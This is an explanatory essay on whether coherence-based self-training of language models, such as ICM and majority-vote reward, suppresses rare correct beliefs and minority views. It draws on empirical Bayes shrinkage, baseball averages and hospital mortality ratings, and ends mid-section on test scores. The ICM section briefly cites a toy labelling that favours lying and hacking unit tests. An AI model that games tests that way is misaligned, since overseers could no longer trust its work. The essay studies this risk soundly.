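# Does coherence-based self-improvement push language models toward majority views?

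## How a model trains on its own consistency, and what losing a minority view would mean

Coherence-based self-improvement is a family of methods for training a language model on its own answers. A procedure searches for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model, and further training makes the model more likely to give those answers, without anyone marking them right or wrong. The risk, which is rather hard to measure, is that answers that fit together well may tend to be conventional. If so, the training would gradually remove beliefs that are rare but correct, along with moral and political positions that few people hold.

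A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text before it. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, the corpus, adjusting the model's internal numbers until the words that actually come next receive high probability. This stage is called pretraining. Given a question, a model that has only been pretrained spreads its probability over many possible answers, and that spread is the pretrained prior. It depends heavily on how often writers in the corpus gave each answer. But the model also generalises, so it can give a fairly high probability to an answer that hardly anyone wrote down, if the rest of the corpus makes that answer likely.

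After pretraining, developers usually train a model on labels, which people create by marking answers as correct or choosing the better of two. Labels cost money and become less reliable as the questions get harder. Self-training is appealing because the model produces the labels or rewards itself. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, point out that self-training cannot create information that the model lacked. They argue that it can still improve the model because scoring a finished response is often easier than producing a good one, so the model's own scores can identify good responses that ordinary sampling rarely produces. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, argue that the pretrained prior provides the missing supervision. Self-training can therefore bring out a rare belief if the prior contains enough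 to support it, but if the prior favors another view, nothing in the procedure corrects it.

### Four ways to train without labels

The most direct method rewards a model for agreeing with itself. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each question, treated the most common one as correct, and gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched it and 0 to the rest. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

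A model can learn a task from worked examples placed in the prompt before the question. Bootstrapping has the model label a batch of questions, uses those labels as the examples for the next pass, and repeats. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) include bootstrapping among the standard methods they test in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a claim, and each rewrites its argument in reply to the other's latest one.

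Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM searches for labels for a whole dataset at once, and they report that it matched training on correct labels on two benchmarks. It takes much more computation than bootstrapping, and Canavan and colleagues cite a result showing that the two methods produce labels of similar accuracy.

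Qiu and colleagues treat debate, bootstrapping and ICM as exact, approximate or modified versions of one search for the answers with the highest joint probability under the model. Majority reward instead compares repeated answers to one question, so an answer the model gives 20% of the time, against a single rival at 80%, will almost never win a vote among 64 samples. Because ICM compares answers to different questions, it can select an answer that is unlikely on its own if the answers to the other questions make it likely.

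### The ICM score, and where the prior settles it

ICM gives every candidate labelling $D$ of a dataset a score:

$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot P(D) - I(D), \qquad P(D) = \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples})$$

$P(D)$, the mutual predictability, is the sum over all labels of the log probability that the pretrained model gives label $y_i$ when the prompt contains the question $x_i$ and every other labelled example. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions; Wen and colleagues start it at 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. The penalty for contradictions prevents the solution of marking everything true, which would score well on predictability alone because each label would be easy to guess from the rest.

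Their illustration uses four statements in two opposed pairs. In the first pair, one statement ranks lying as more harmless than honesty, and the other reverses that ranking. The second pair does the same for hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a piece of code) and writing correct code. Labeling each statement true or false allows sixteen combinations. The consistency rule requires exactly one true statement in each pair, which leaves four combinations. Two of those are mixed. For example, one ranks honesty above lying but hacking the tests above writing correct code. Labels in a mixed set predict each other badly. That leaves the conventional set, which ranks honesty and correct code higher, and its mirror image, which ranks lying and hacking higher.

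The mirror image contains no contradiction either, and its labels also fit a single (unpleasant) idea. The original labels score higher because the model's pretrained prior gives more probability to the pro-honesty and pro-correct-code statements both being true than to both being false. Losing the mirror image does no harm in this case. But the same calculation should apply to a contested question on which two camps each hold a consistent set of views. Logic rules out neither set, and if both are equally coherent, the one with more support in the prior scores higher.

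A few thousand items have too many possible labellings to score them all, so ICM searches for a good one. It starts from a small number of examples with random labels, typically eight. At each step it picks an example, favouring those with logical ties to examples that already have labels, and assigns the label that the model gives the highest probability, given all the current labels. If the new label contradicts an old one, the algorithm tries each consistent combination for the two and keeps the one that scores best. It then compares the total score before and after the step. It always accepts a better score, and accepts a worse one with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change and $T$ is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls during the search, making the algorithm less likely to accept a given drop in score. On the benchmarks this takes two to four steps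 per item. Developers then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the finished labels.

The search repairs contradictions before scoring, which helps unpopular labels. A correct new label that clashes with wrong old ones has a chance to overturn them, whereas a simpler procedure would reject it at once. But the repair still keeps whichever combination of labels scores best under the pretrained model.

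### Three things a model could lose

A rare correct belief is a true answer that has lower probability under the pretrained prior than some false answer. For example, most signers of the US Declaration of Independence signed it on 2 August 1776, but popular accounts give the date as 4 July. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the July date and 30% to the August date, and self-training lowers the August figure to 5%. The model has got worse, and anyone can show this from the historical record.

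A minority value position is a stance on a contested moral or political question that is held by a smaller share of people, or expressed in a smaller share of the corpus. For these positions, there may be no such record to consult. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to moral judgements and scored the results against human labels. One of its test sets, ETHICS, keeps items on which annotators largely agreed (four out of five, for instance) and excludes ambiguous ones. High accuracy on ETHICS therefore means agreement with a consensus, largely among English-speaking annotators in the US, Canada and the UK. This accuracy doesn't measure what happened to a position that two in five people hold, because the test leaves out such items.

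Canavan and colleagues instead mix solutions to maths problems with normative political claims, both liberal and conservative. They say a good method gives correct solutions very high truth scores, wrong solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between. That seems the better target. A test that scored a model against one camp's answers would assume the point in dispute, even if moral questions have right answers, as some philosophers hold. Researchers can instead measure what share of the model's answers take each position, and whether training changed that share.

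The remaining kind of loss is lower accuracy for a group of people who are thinly represented in the data. This can happen on questions that have right answers, even if the group holds no unusual opinions. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) studied an older, related method in which a classifier learns from a few true labels plus many labels it generates itself. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with 25 true labels per class, accuracy on cars started high and kept improving, while accuracy on dogs started low and stayed low. When the experimenters cut five of the classes, including dogs, to 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell during training. If a classifier starts out weak on a class, many of its own labels are wrong, and training makes it consistent about the wrong answer. Dogs lagged even when every class had the same number of labels, so the harm comes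 from low accuracy at the start, and scarce data is only one cause of that.

### A minority of what?

A view's share of the training text can differ a lot from its share of the population, because some groups write more per person than others. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three openly documented model families and used a classifier to sort them by political leaning. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. There were 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, depending on the corpus, and more than six times as many in one dataset for later fine-tuning. The classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in validation, so the real imbalance could be larger.

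Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data also had a correlation of 0.88 with the models' stances. This result covers only eight issues and three model families, and a correlation does not show that the text caused the models' stances. Still, it is consistent with the prior following the corpus. If it does, a right-leaning position could be a minority view in the model's prior even in a country whose voters split evenly. Training that favours the corpus majority might move a model towards or away from what most people think, depending on the question.

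### Shrinkage and sharpening

Two separate processes can make a rare answer rarer, and they are easy to confuse. For example, suppose a question has two candidate answers, A at 80% and B at 20%.

Suppose the model now gets a document that is three times as likely to exist if B is true as if A is. With even prior odds, that evidence would put B at 75%. But the prior odds were four to one for A, so the combined odds are four to three for A, and B ends up at 43%. The prior has pulled the estimate from 75% back towards the usual answer, an effect called shrinkage. This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, and it is correct if 80 to 20 is a fair record of how such questions turn out, but it does harm when the case at hand is an exception. More evidence can overcome the prior. A second, independent document of the same strength would bring the odds to nine to four for B, or 69%.

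A model can be sharpened without any new document. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes sharpening as reweighting a model's outputs so that likely ones become likelier and unlikely ones less likely. The simplest way is to raise every probability to a power greater than one and rescale. Squaring 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 94% and 6%, although the model has learned nothing new about the question. Rewarding the majority answer can have the same effect. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses one complete update as multiplying the winning answer's probability by a constant and then rescaling. With a constant of four, 80/20 again becomes 94/6. If the updates continue on a single question, the model moves towards its current majority answer and then stops changing, according to *Collective Dynamics of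 Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026).

The two processes can also compound. If sharpening has already moved the shares to 94/6, the two documents that would have raised B to 69% raise it only to 36%, and it takes a third document to put B ahead.

### Measuring a loss

The basic measurement compares the model before and after training. For a value position, the measure is the share of answers that express it. For rare correct beliefs, it is accuracy on the questions where the prior favours a false answer, reported separately from the average. If a test has 95 ordinary questions and 5 of this kind, and accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on the ordinary ones but drops from 40% to 20% on the others, overall accuracy still rises from 78% to just under 82%. Zhu and colleagues propose a "benefit ratio" for the same purpose. It is the normalised gain in accuracy, calculated separately for each group, and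 it is negative when that group's accuracy falls.

Almost any further training shifts a model's answers somewhat, so a change alone does not show that the method is at fault. The comparison needs a control, which is the same model after the same amount of training on other labels. Correct labels are the obvious choice where they exist. Wen and colleagues built a different control, a set of labels exactly as accurate as ICM's but with the errors scattered at random, and the ICM labels worked better. They suspect that ICM's labels agree more closely with the model's own understanding of the task. That agreement would have a drawback for a rare belief, because errors that follow the prior will tend to fall on the questions where the prior is wrong. Overall accuracy could not reveal this, because the two sets of labels are equally accurate by design.

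The number of answers sampled also matters. An answer with a 20% share appears at least once in ten samples about 89% of the time, while one with a 6% share does so about 45% of the time. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that the chance of finding a correct answer in several tries fell as sharpening grew stronger, although mild sharpening, with a power of 1.5, raised it. Testing only one strength could therefore miss either the harm or the benefit.

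Distinguishing shrinkage from sharpening requires asking each question with and without evidence for the rare answer, B. If B's share drops when the prompt contains no evidence, the training has sharpened the model. If a document that used to triple the odds of B now only doubles them, the model has come to discount evidence more heavily, which is shrinkage. The comparison should use odds because evidence of the same strength changes B's percentage by different amounts depending on where it starts. Tripling the odds raises B from 20% to 43%, but from 6% to only 16%.

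## Empirical Bayes: why shrinkage helps on average and hurts the unusual case

Statisticians have studied shrinkage since the 1950s, and in simple settings they can calculate exactly which estimates it improves and which it makes worse. In the standard problem, a statistician estimates many quantities at once, such as the abilities of many players or the cure rates of many drugs, from one noisy measurement of each. How far the results apply to a language model's beliefs is a separate question.

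### Estimating many means at once

The true values are $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ and the measurements are $X_1, \dots, X_k$. Each $X_i$ is $\theta_i$ plus independent noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The obvious estimate of $\theta_i$ is $X_i$. Its expected squared error is 1, so the total over all $k$ quantities is $k$.

In 1956 Charles Stein showed that, with three or more quantities, some other rule has a lower total expected error whatever the true values happen to be. Willard James and Stein published a simple rule of this kind in 1961. As Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, write it, the estimate is

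$$\hat\theta_i = \mu_i + \left(1 - \frac{k-2}{S}\right)(X_i - \mu_i), \qquad S = \sum_j (X_j - \mu_j)^2$$

Here $\mu_i$ is any guess at $\theta_i$ made in advance. The James-Stein estimator moves every measurement towards its guess by the same proportion, $(k-2)/S$. If the guesses are bad, $S$ is large and the measurements hardly move. If the guesses are exactly right, the total expected error is 2, however many quantities there are. For 18 quantities, the raw measurements have a total expected error of 18.

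People call this result Stein's paradox because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated. Shrinkage works because noise spreads the measurements out. On average, $S$ exceeds the total squared distance between the true values and the guesses by $k$. The measurements as a set therefore lie too far from the guesses, and moving them all partway in reduces the total error. But the theorem covers only the total, and any single estimate can get worse.

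A Bayesian argument leads to the same formula. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. Bayes' rule then removes a fraction $1/(1+\tau^2)$ of each measurement's distance from $\mu$. If $\tau^2$ is unknown, we can estimate it from the measurements, because their variance around $\mu$ is $1+\tau^2$. The quantity $(k-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of the fraction to remove, and substituting it gives the James-Stein formula. This approach is called empirical Bayes, and it estimates the prior from the same cases that the prior then helps to estimate. Estimating $\tau^2$ loses little accuracy. With 20 quantities and $\tau^2 = 1$, the expected error per quantity is 0.55, compared with 0.50 when $\tau^2$ is known and 1 for the raw measurements.

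The centre is usually unknown too, so statisticians shrink towards the average of all the measurements. The guarantee on the total error then holds only for four or more quantities.

### Clemente's batting average

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times in the 1970 season. They used only those turns to predict each player's batting average (the share of official turns at bat that end in a hit) for the rest of the season. Most of the players had another 200 to 600 turns. Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente, whose earlier seasons had shown him to be an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme case to be difficult for the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 turns on either of two dates that spring.

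With the averages rescaled so that the noise variance was about 1, the formula removed 79% of each player's distance from the group mean. The total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage gave the better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

Clemente was one of the other three. He had hit .400 in his first 45 turns at bat, the shrunken estimate was .290, and he went on to hit .346. The pull towards the group was clearly too strong, but his raw average was off by almost as much in the other direction, so shrinkage made his estimate only slightly worse that season. The stronger objection comes from Efron (2010), who points out in *The Future of Indirect Evidence* that baseball fans had good reason to think Clemente unusual, and that the method relied too heavily on a group of less talented players to estimate his average. He calls this the "Clemente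 problem".

The other players show why the formula shrinks the averages so much: 45 turns at bat are too few to reliably tell a great hitter from a lucky one, or a poor hitter from a good one in a slump. Johnstone started at .333 and then hit .222. Howard started at .356 and then hit .276, very close to his shrunken estimate of .281. Thurman Munson, at the bottom of the list, started at .178. Shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, and he hit .316 for the rest of the season.

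Predictions can also have a low total error while using little of each player's own record. Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, compared several predictions for the same 18 players, including one that gives every player the group mean of .265. The group-mean prediction had a mean squared error of 0.00135, against 0.00418 for the raw averages and 0.00120 for normal shrinkage. Ignoring all differences between the players therefore achieved about 95% of normal shrinkage's improvement over the raw averages.

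*Rejoinder* (Efron, 2010) treats the same batting averages as cure rates for 18 experimental drugs for a horrible disease, where a bad estimate could do more harm than in baseball. Shrinkage lowers the best drug's estimated cure rate from .400 to .294. (This differs slightly from Clemente's .290 because this version shrinks the rates directly, without rescaling.) The best drug still ranks first because all the rates shrink by the same proportion. But it would now lose to an established treatment with a known cure rate of .320, even if its own true rate were .346.

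### Ensemble risk and individual risk

In statistics, risk means expected error. Ensemble risk is the average of this error over all cases, while individual risk is the expected error for one case with a particular true value. A small example shows how much the two can differ.

Let the noise variance be 1, and let the true values follow a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Bayes' rule then halves every measurement. For a person whose true value is $t$, the error is

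$$\frac{X}{2} - t = \frac{X - t}{2} - \frac{t}{2}$$

The term $(X-t)/2$ is noise, and halving it cuts its variance to 0.25. The term $-t/2$ is bias, a pull towards 0 that is the same every time. Squaring and averaging gives the individual risk:

$$R(t) = 0.25 + 0.25\,t^2$$

The average of $t^2$ under the prior is 1, so the ensemble risk is 0.5, half of what it would be without shrinkage. For someone at $t = 0$, the risk is only 0.25. But the risk passes 1 when $t^2$ is greater than 3, that is, when $t$ is more than about 1.73 from 0. About 8% of people are that far from 0, and they would be better off in expectation with the raw measurement. Their average risk is about 1.43, against 0.42 for the other 92%. The risk is 2.5 at $t = 3$ and grows without limit as $t$ moves further from 0.

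A defender of Bayes' rule can fairly object that the 8% are hard to identify. If the prior is right, people whose *measurement* is 3 have true values that average 1.5, and fewer than 2% of them have a true value of 3 or more, so halving the measurement is right on average. People whose *true value* is 3 have measurements that average 3, so halving gives estimates that are too low by 1.5 on average. Both calculations are correct, but they average over different people. Someone who has only the measurement and trusts the prior should use the first calculation. Shrinkage still hurts a person whose true value is 3, and anyone to whom the prior does not apply.

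More data reduces the damage. With nine independent measurements of each person, Bayes' rule keeps 90% of their average instead of half. The risk at $t = 3$ is then 0.18, compared with 0.11 for the unshrunken average. But the share of people who lose something rises from about 8% to about 15%, because the unshrunken average is now so accurate that even slight shrinkage can make it worse. Their losses are small and continue to fall as the data accumulate.

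The James-Stein estimator has a similar problem, although its guarantee on total risk limits how severe the problem can be. Efron and Morris report that one component's risk can reach roughly $k/4$ times the risk of the raw measurement. For the 18 players, the maximum was 4.60 times.

### When the unusual cases form a group

Shrinkage can hurt a whole subgroup as well as separate individuals. Suppose 100 people in a large population all have a true value of 3, while the rest of the population follows the prior. Their measurements average about 3, so halving each one gives estimates that average about 1.5. Averaging over more members of the subgroup doesn't remove this error, because every member's estimate is biased in the same direction.

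Averaging the halved estimates across 100 people cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the estimated group mean is wrong by nearly the same amount every time. Shrinkage multiplies the expected squared error by 2.5 for a single member and by about 225 for the group mean (2.25 against 0.01). It also halves the apparent difference between this subgroup and the rest of the population.

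If the subgroup makes up 1% of the population, this raises the ensemble risk only from 0.50 to 0.52, still well below 1. The 100 related measurements all came out high, which is ample evidence about the group, but a rule that halves each measurement separately doesn't use that evidence.

### Capping the pull

Efron and Morris proposed a direct remedy in the early 1970s, which they called limited translation. It follows the Bayes rule until that would move a measurement by more than some fixed amount $c$, and from there on moves it by exactly $c$. For noise variance 1 and a normal prior with mean 0 and variance $A$, the rule is

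$$\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{A}{A+1}\,x & \text{if } |x| \le c\,(A+1) \\[2mm] x - c\,\operatorname{sign}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example above, $A$ is 1. With a cap of $c = 1$, a measurement of 2 still becomes 1, but a measurement of 3 becomes 2 instead of 1.5, and 6 becomes 5 instead of 3. The risk is now at most $1 + c^2 = 2$, however far out the true value lies.

When the prior is right, the cap raises the average risk, because the uncapped rule is then the best available on average. *Multivariate limited translation hierarchical Bayes estimators* (Ghosh, Papageorgiou and Forrester, 2009) proves that the average risk of the capped rule is a weighted average of the risks with full shrinkage and with none. The weight depends on how far out the cap takes effect, measured in standard deviations of the data. In the example, a cap of 1 loses just under 6% of the reduction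 in risk from full shrinkage, so the average risk rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. That seems a small increase, given that the cap limits the individual risk to 2 when it would otherwise be unlimited.

But the cap only limits the bias. The subgroup at 3 now gets an estimated mean of about 2.04, which is better than 1.5, but the error still has the same sign for every member, so it does not average out.

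On the baseball data, Efron and Morris set a cap that should keep 80% of the savings. The largest individual risk fell from 4.60 to 1.52, and Clemente's estimate rose to .351, almost exactly right. Munson's estimate got worse because the cap applies equally to unusually low averages. It dropped from .244 to .218, though he went on to hit .316. The total error was a little higher than with full shrinkage. A looser cap, meant to keep 90% of the savings, happened to beat full shrinkage, with a total error of about 4.5 against 5.01. With only 18 players, one of them chosen for being exceptional, this is weak evidence that caps improve accuracy on average. It does illustrate that a cap protecting people who really are unusual also corrects flukes less.

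### Priors that expect exceptions

Instead of imposing a cap from outside, Pericchi and Perez get a similar effect from Bayes' rule itself by changing the shape of the prior. They trace the Clemente problem to statisticians habitually combining a normal prior with a squared-error penalty.

A normal prior has light tails, so it gives almost no probability to true values far from the centre. A measurement of 10 could come from a true value near 10 or from a huge error in measuring an ordinary case. When the prior and the noise are both normal with variance 1, these explanations are equally unlikely, and the estimate is halfway between them, at 5. A Cauchy prior is also bell-shaped, but its tails fall off far more slowly. A true value near 10 is rare but plausible under this prior, while a measurement error of 10 is still almost impossible, so the estimate stays at about 9.8. As a measurement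 moves away from the centre, the pull back towards the centre grows at first under a Cauchy prior, then shrinks towards zero. Under a double-exponential prior, which has tails between the other two, the pull levels off, which nearly reproduces limited translation.

Pericchi and Perez estimated Clemente's average at .290 with the normal prior, .304 with the double-exponential and .314 with the Cauchy. The Cauchy prior also reduced the mean squared error over all 18 players by about 5%, so on these data the protection did not reduce average accuracy. Munson's estimate again moved the wrong way, from .245 to .238. The normal prior did slightly better on two conventional scores for choosing between models, but the differences were far smaller than their margins of error. A sample of 18 contains too few extreme cases to show the shape of the tails, so in practice the statistician has to assume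 in advance how common exceptions are.

That decision can depend on values as well as facts. Pericchi and Perez show that a Cauchy prior with the ordinary squared-error penalty gives the same estimates as a normal prior with a penalty that counts errors on unusual cases more heavily. Someone who believes exceptions are very rare but thinks mistakes about them are especially bad can therefore reach the same estimates as someone who believes exceptions are fairly common.

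### What a limit on individual risk costs

*Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, by Koenker and Gu (2026), returns to a proposal that Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann made in 1952. Their restricted Bayes rule has the lowest possible average risk under the chosen prior $G_0$, subject to a ceiling on the risk for every individual:

$$\min_\delta \; r(G_0, \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_\theta R(\delta, \theta) \le 1 + b$$

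Here $r$ is the average risk, $R$ is the individual risk and $b$ is the most extra risk, beyond that of the raw measurement, that any individual may bear. Hodges and Lehmann proved that this problem is equivalent to one in which the prior is only partly trusted. The prior describes a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the cases, and an opponent places the remaining share $\varepsilon$ wherever they do the most harm. The rule that does best against this opponent is also the restricted Bayes rule for some ceiling $b$. Statisticians long considered such rules too messy to use, but Koenker and Gu compute them quickly with modern optimisation software. A simplified version of the problem with a normal prior gives exactly Efron and Morris's capped rule.

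The table applies that capped rule to the running example. The average risks come from Koenker and Gu's simulations with 1,000 cases, in which the original prior was correct. The other columns follow from the rule's formula.

| Share of cases the prior may miss ($\varepsilon$) | Cap on the pull ($c$) | Average risk | Highest individual risk | Estimated mean of a subgroup at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
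| 0 (full shrinkage) | none | 0.50 | unlimited | 1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.21 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.37 | 2.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 1.15 | 2.61 |
| raw measurements | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The first step away from full shrinkage raises average error only a little, but later steps raise it more and add less protection. Even the strictest cap in the table keeps more than half of shrinkage's reduction in average error while removing about three quarters of the subgroup's bias.

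These increases in average risk assume that there are no exceptions beyond those the prior expects. If there are, a cap on shrinkage can lower even the average risk. With a cap of 1, this happens once about 4% of the population has a true value of 3, or about 0.6% has a true value of 5. The increase also depends on the prior. When true values can only be 2 or -2, the correct prior is very informative and full shrinkage has an average risk of 0.27. The best version of Koenker and Gu's restricted rules raises it to between 0.31 and 0.58. Koenker and Gu call the choice of settings such as $\varepsilon$ "a delicate issue", and their method still requires that choice.

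So far the noise has been normal, which makes large measurement errors almost impossible. When Koenker and Gu allow for occasional large errors in the same paper, however, the estimates shrink extreme measurements more, because an extreme measurement is now more likely to be a mistake. A statistician should therefore shrink outliers less when worried about unusual people and more when worried about faulty data. An extreme measurement looks the same in both cases, so the choice requires outside knowledge of whether unusual people or faulty measurements are more common.

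### Whose data count

All of these remedies weaken the pull towards the same centre. Another option is to change the centre. Clemente's estimate was low because Efron and Morris compared him with 17 players who happened to have batted 45 times by a certain date. Comparing him with players who had similar records in earlier seasons would have pulled his estimate towards a much higher average.

In the running example, this almost completely solves the subgroup's problem. Suppose the 100 members vary a little around a mean of 3, with a variance of 0.25. The average risk is about 2.56 if we halve their measurements, 1 if we use the raw measurements, and about 0.21 if we shrink the measurements towards their own observed mean. The group mean is now estimated at about 3. The harm therefore came from shrinking towards the wrong centre, not from shrinkage itself. With the right centre, this subgroup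 benefits from shrinkage more than the general population does.

However, shrinking towards the subgroup's mean hurts members who are unusual within the subgroup. A member whose true value is 1 is ordinary in the whole population, and had a risk of 0.5 under the common rule. The subgroup's rule pulls that member's estimate strongly towards 3, which raises the risk to about 2.6. Small subgroups also give unreliable means. With four members, the average risk within the subgroup would be about 0.4, roughly double the figure for 100 members.

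*Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (Efron, 2019) shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of reference group. Researchers scanned the brains of six dyslexic children and six others, and compared the two groups at 15,443 locations. At one location, the difference was 2.3 standard deviations after an adjustment for position in the brain. Shrinking it using all the locations gives an estimate of 0.557. Using only the 2,401 locations in a band around the same distance from the back of the brain gives 1.40, and using only the 186 at exactly that distance gives 1.32. The standard error rises from 0.043 with all the locations to 0.146 with the 186, and Efron warns that even these figures are too small because neighbouring locations are not independent. A narrower reference group is more relevant but gives a less stable estimate, and Efron concludes that the choice is partly a scientific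 question that statistics alone cannot settle.

Dividing the cases into groups can also make some estimates worse. In another example, Efron and Morris estimated 17 error rates of a statistical test, then let the amount of shrinkage differ between two sets of them. The total loss fell slightly, from 10.2 to 9.9, but the loss in one set rose from 4.2 to 4.5.

A single high measurement is weak evidence that a case belongs outside the reference group. Efron describes an "opt-out" method that gives each case some probability of not belonging to the group. He tries it on a measurement of 5, which is higher than 47 of the 50 others, starting from a 5% chance that any given case is an outsider. The method raises that chance only to 8.8%, and the probability that the true value exceeds 5 rises from 18% to 21%. Shrinking a case toward a different centre therefore usually depends on a label that somebody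 attached beforehand, such as a player's past record or a position in the brain. When the cases are hospitals or people taking a test, choosing that label also means deciding which of them to compare with each other.

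## Where shrinkage has been used to judge people and groups

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, had to choose a reference group for every hospital whose death rate it published. Its website, Hospital Compare, estimated how likely patients were to die within 30 days of arriving at each hospital with a heart attack. The national death rate was about 15%, but most hospitals treated too few heart attacks for their own records to give a reliable estimate. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), a white paper that Medicare commissioned from a committee of statisticians, reports that the median hospital had 15 such Medicare patients in 2006, and a quarter had fewer than five. A hospital with two patients can only have a raw death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%. The committee thought a true rate below 5% or above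 25% was extremely unlikely, so it considered some form of shrinkage necessary.

### Small hospitals that looked average

Medicare's model adjusted for how ill the patients were, then shrank each hospital's remaining difference towards a single national average. It shrank the difference more for hospitals with fewer patients. As a rough illustration, suppose that true death rates average 15% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A hospital's own death rate then gets a weight of about $n/(n+319)$, where $n$ is its number of patients. If 30% of patients die, the estimate is 15.5% for a hospital with 10 patients and 27.9% for one with 2,000.

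This is right on average if small hospitals are as good as large ones, but the evidence suggested they were not. Ross, Normand and Wang (2010) studied 734,972 heart-attack admissions at 4,128 hospitals and found that mortality was lower at hospitals that treated more patients. They found the same pattern for heart failure and pneumonia. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010) studied 208,157 heart-attack patients and found that Medicare's model badly underestimated mortality at low-volume hospitals.

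George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, checked the model against new patients. They had records of 377,615 heart-attack cases from two and a half years, and fitted the model without the last six months. In those six months, 1,302 patients went to the least busy fifth of hospitals, which had treated at most 23 Medicare heart attacks in three years. The researchers matched each of them with five patients of similar age, medical history and estimated risk at the busiest fifth of hospitals. Matching was necessary because patients at the least busy hospitals were older (84 on average, against 78) and sicker.

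| | Death rate at small hospitals | Death rate of matched patients at large hospitals | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% | 8.5 |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| Predicted when the centre depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% | 7.7 |

The model in the last row is like Medicare's, except that it shrinks each hospital's estimated rate towards the average for hospitals of similar volume. This change closes most of the gap. No single small hospital's results could have exposed the error, because a handful of deaths is compatible with a wide range of true rates, but adding up the predictions for all the small hospitals makes it obvious. George and colleagues recommend checking more generally that predictions about individual cases, added together, don't contradict good evidence about the group.

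The white paper, which predates this test, defended shrinkage in general and was cautious about changing the centre. The committee said that evaluating shrinking toward centres that depend on hospital characteristics was a top priority, but it neither endorsed nor rejected volume as one of those characteristics. It worried that poor care might cause low volume, if patients avoid hospitals with bad records, which would complicate any claim that small size causes deaths. But a patient choosing a hospital needs to know the risk whatever its cause. George and colleagues also found that mortality was strongly associated with the number of beds, which was counted before their study period began.

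The committee also suspected that small hospitals might have sicker patients in ways that the records miss. This suspicion is harder to dismiss because, as George and colleagues acknowledge, matching can only balance the conditions that appear in the data. Some of the 8.5 points may therefore still reflect illness rather than care.

The committee's other concern was fairness to good small hospitals. Suppose small hospitals average 23% and one of them, with 10 patients, has a true rate of 15%. Shrinking towards the national average estimates its rate almost exactly, whereas shrinking towards its peers gives about 22.8%. In the Medicare data, the old model classed all 1,116 hospitals in the lowest quarter by volume as average. The most detailed new model, which also used staffing levels and the ability to perform certain heart procedures, classed 906 of them as high-mortality, 210 as average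 and none as low-mortality. With so little data on each hospital, its classification depends mostly on the record of similar hospitals. George and colleagues suggest publishing the uncertainty with each estimate and looking for further characteristics that distinguish the better small hospitals.

A later paper, *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020), found less fault with Medicare's method. It analysed 115,084 heart-valve replacements at 1,166 hospitals. Hospitals with fewer than 25 cases had 1.90 times as many deaths as their patients' condition predicted, but the standard method gave this group a median estimate of 1.02. Shrinking estimates toward volume-based centres removed the discrepancy. When the researchers converted both sets of estimates into ratings of one to five stars, the two methods disagreed on 29% of the hospitals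 with fewer than 25 cases, but on only 9% to 11% of those in the higher-volume groups. Medicare publishes ratings only for hospitals with at least 25 cases, and Glance and colleagues conclude that the standard method does not distort these ratings.

This is a better defense of the star ratings than of the estimates behind them. Hospitals with 25 to 49 cases had 1.37 times the expected deaths, but their median estimate was 0.98. The 25-case minimum would also have left a quarter of the hospitals in this study unrated, and those hospitals had the worst outcomes as a group.

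### Equal scores, unequal estimates

Grouping hospitals by size may be contentious among statisticians, but grouping people is contentious for almost everyone. Test scores show what is at stake. A person's true score is the average that the person would get over many equivalent tests. A formula named after the psychologist Truman Kelley estimates it as

$$\hat{T} = (1-r)\,\mu + r\,x$$

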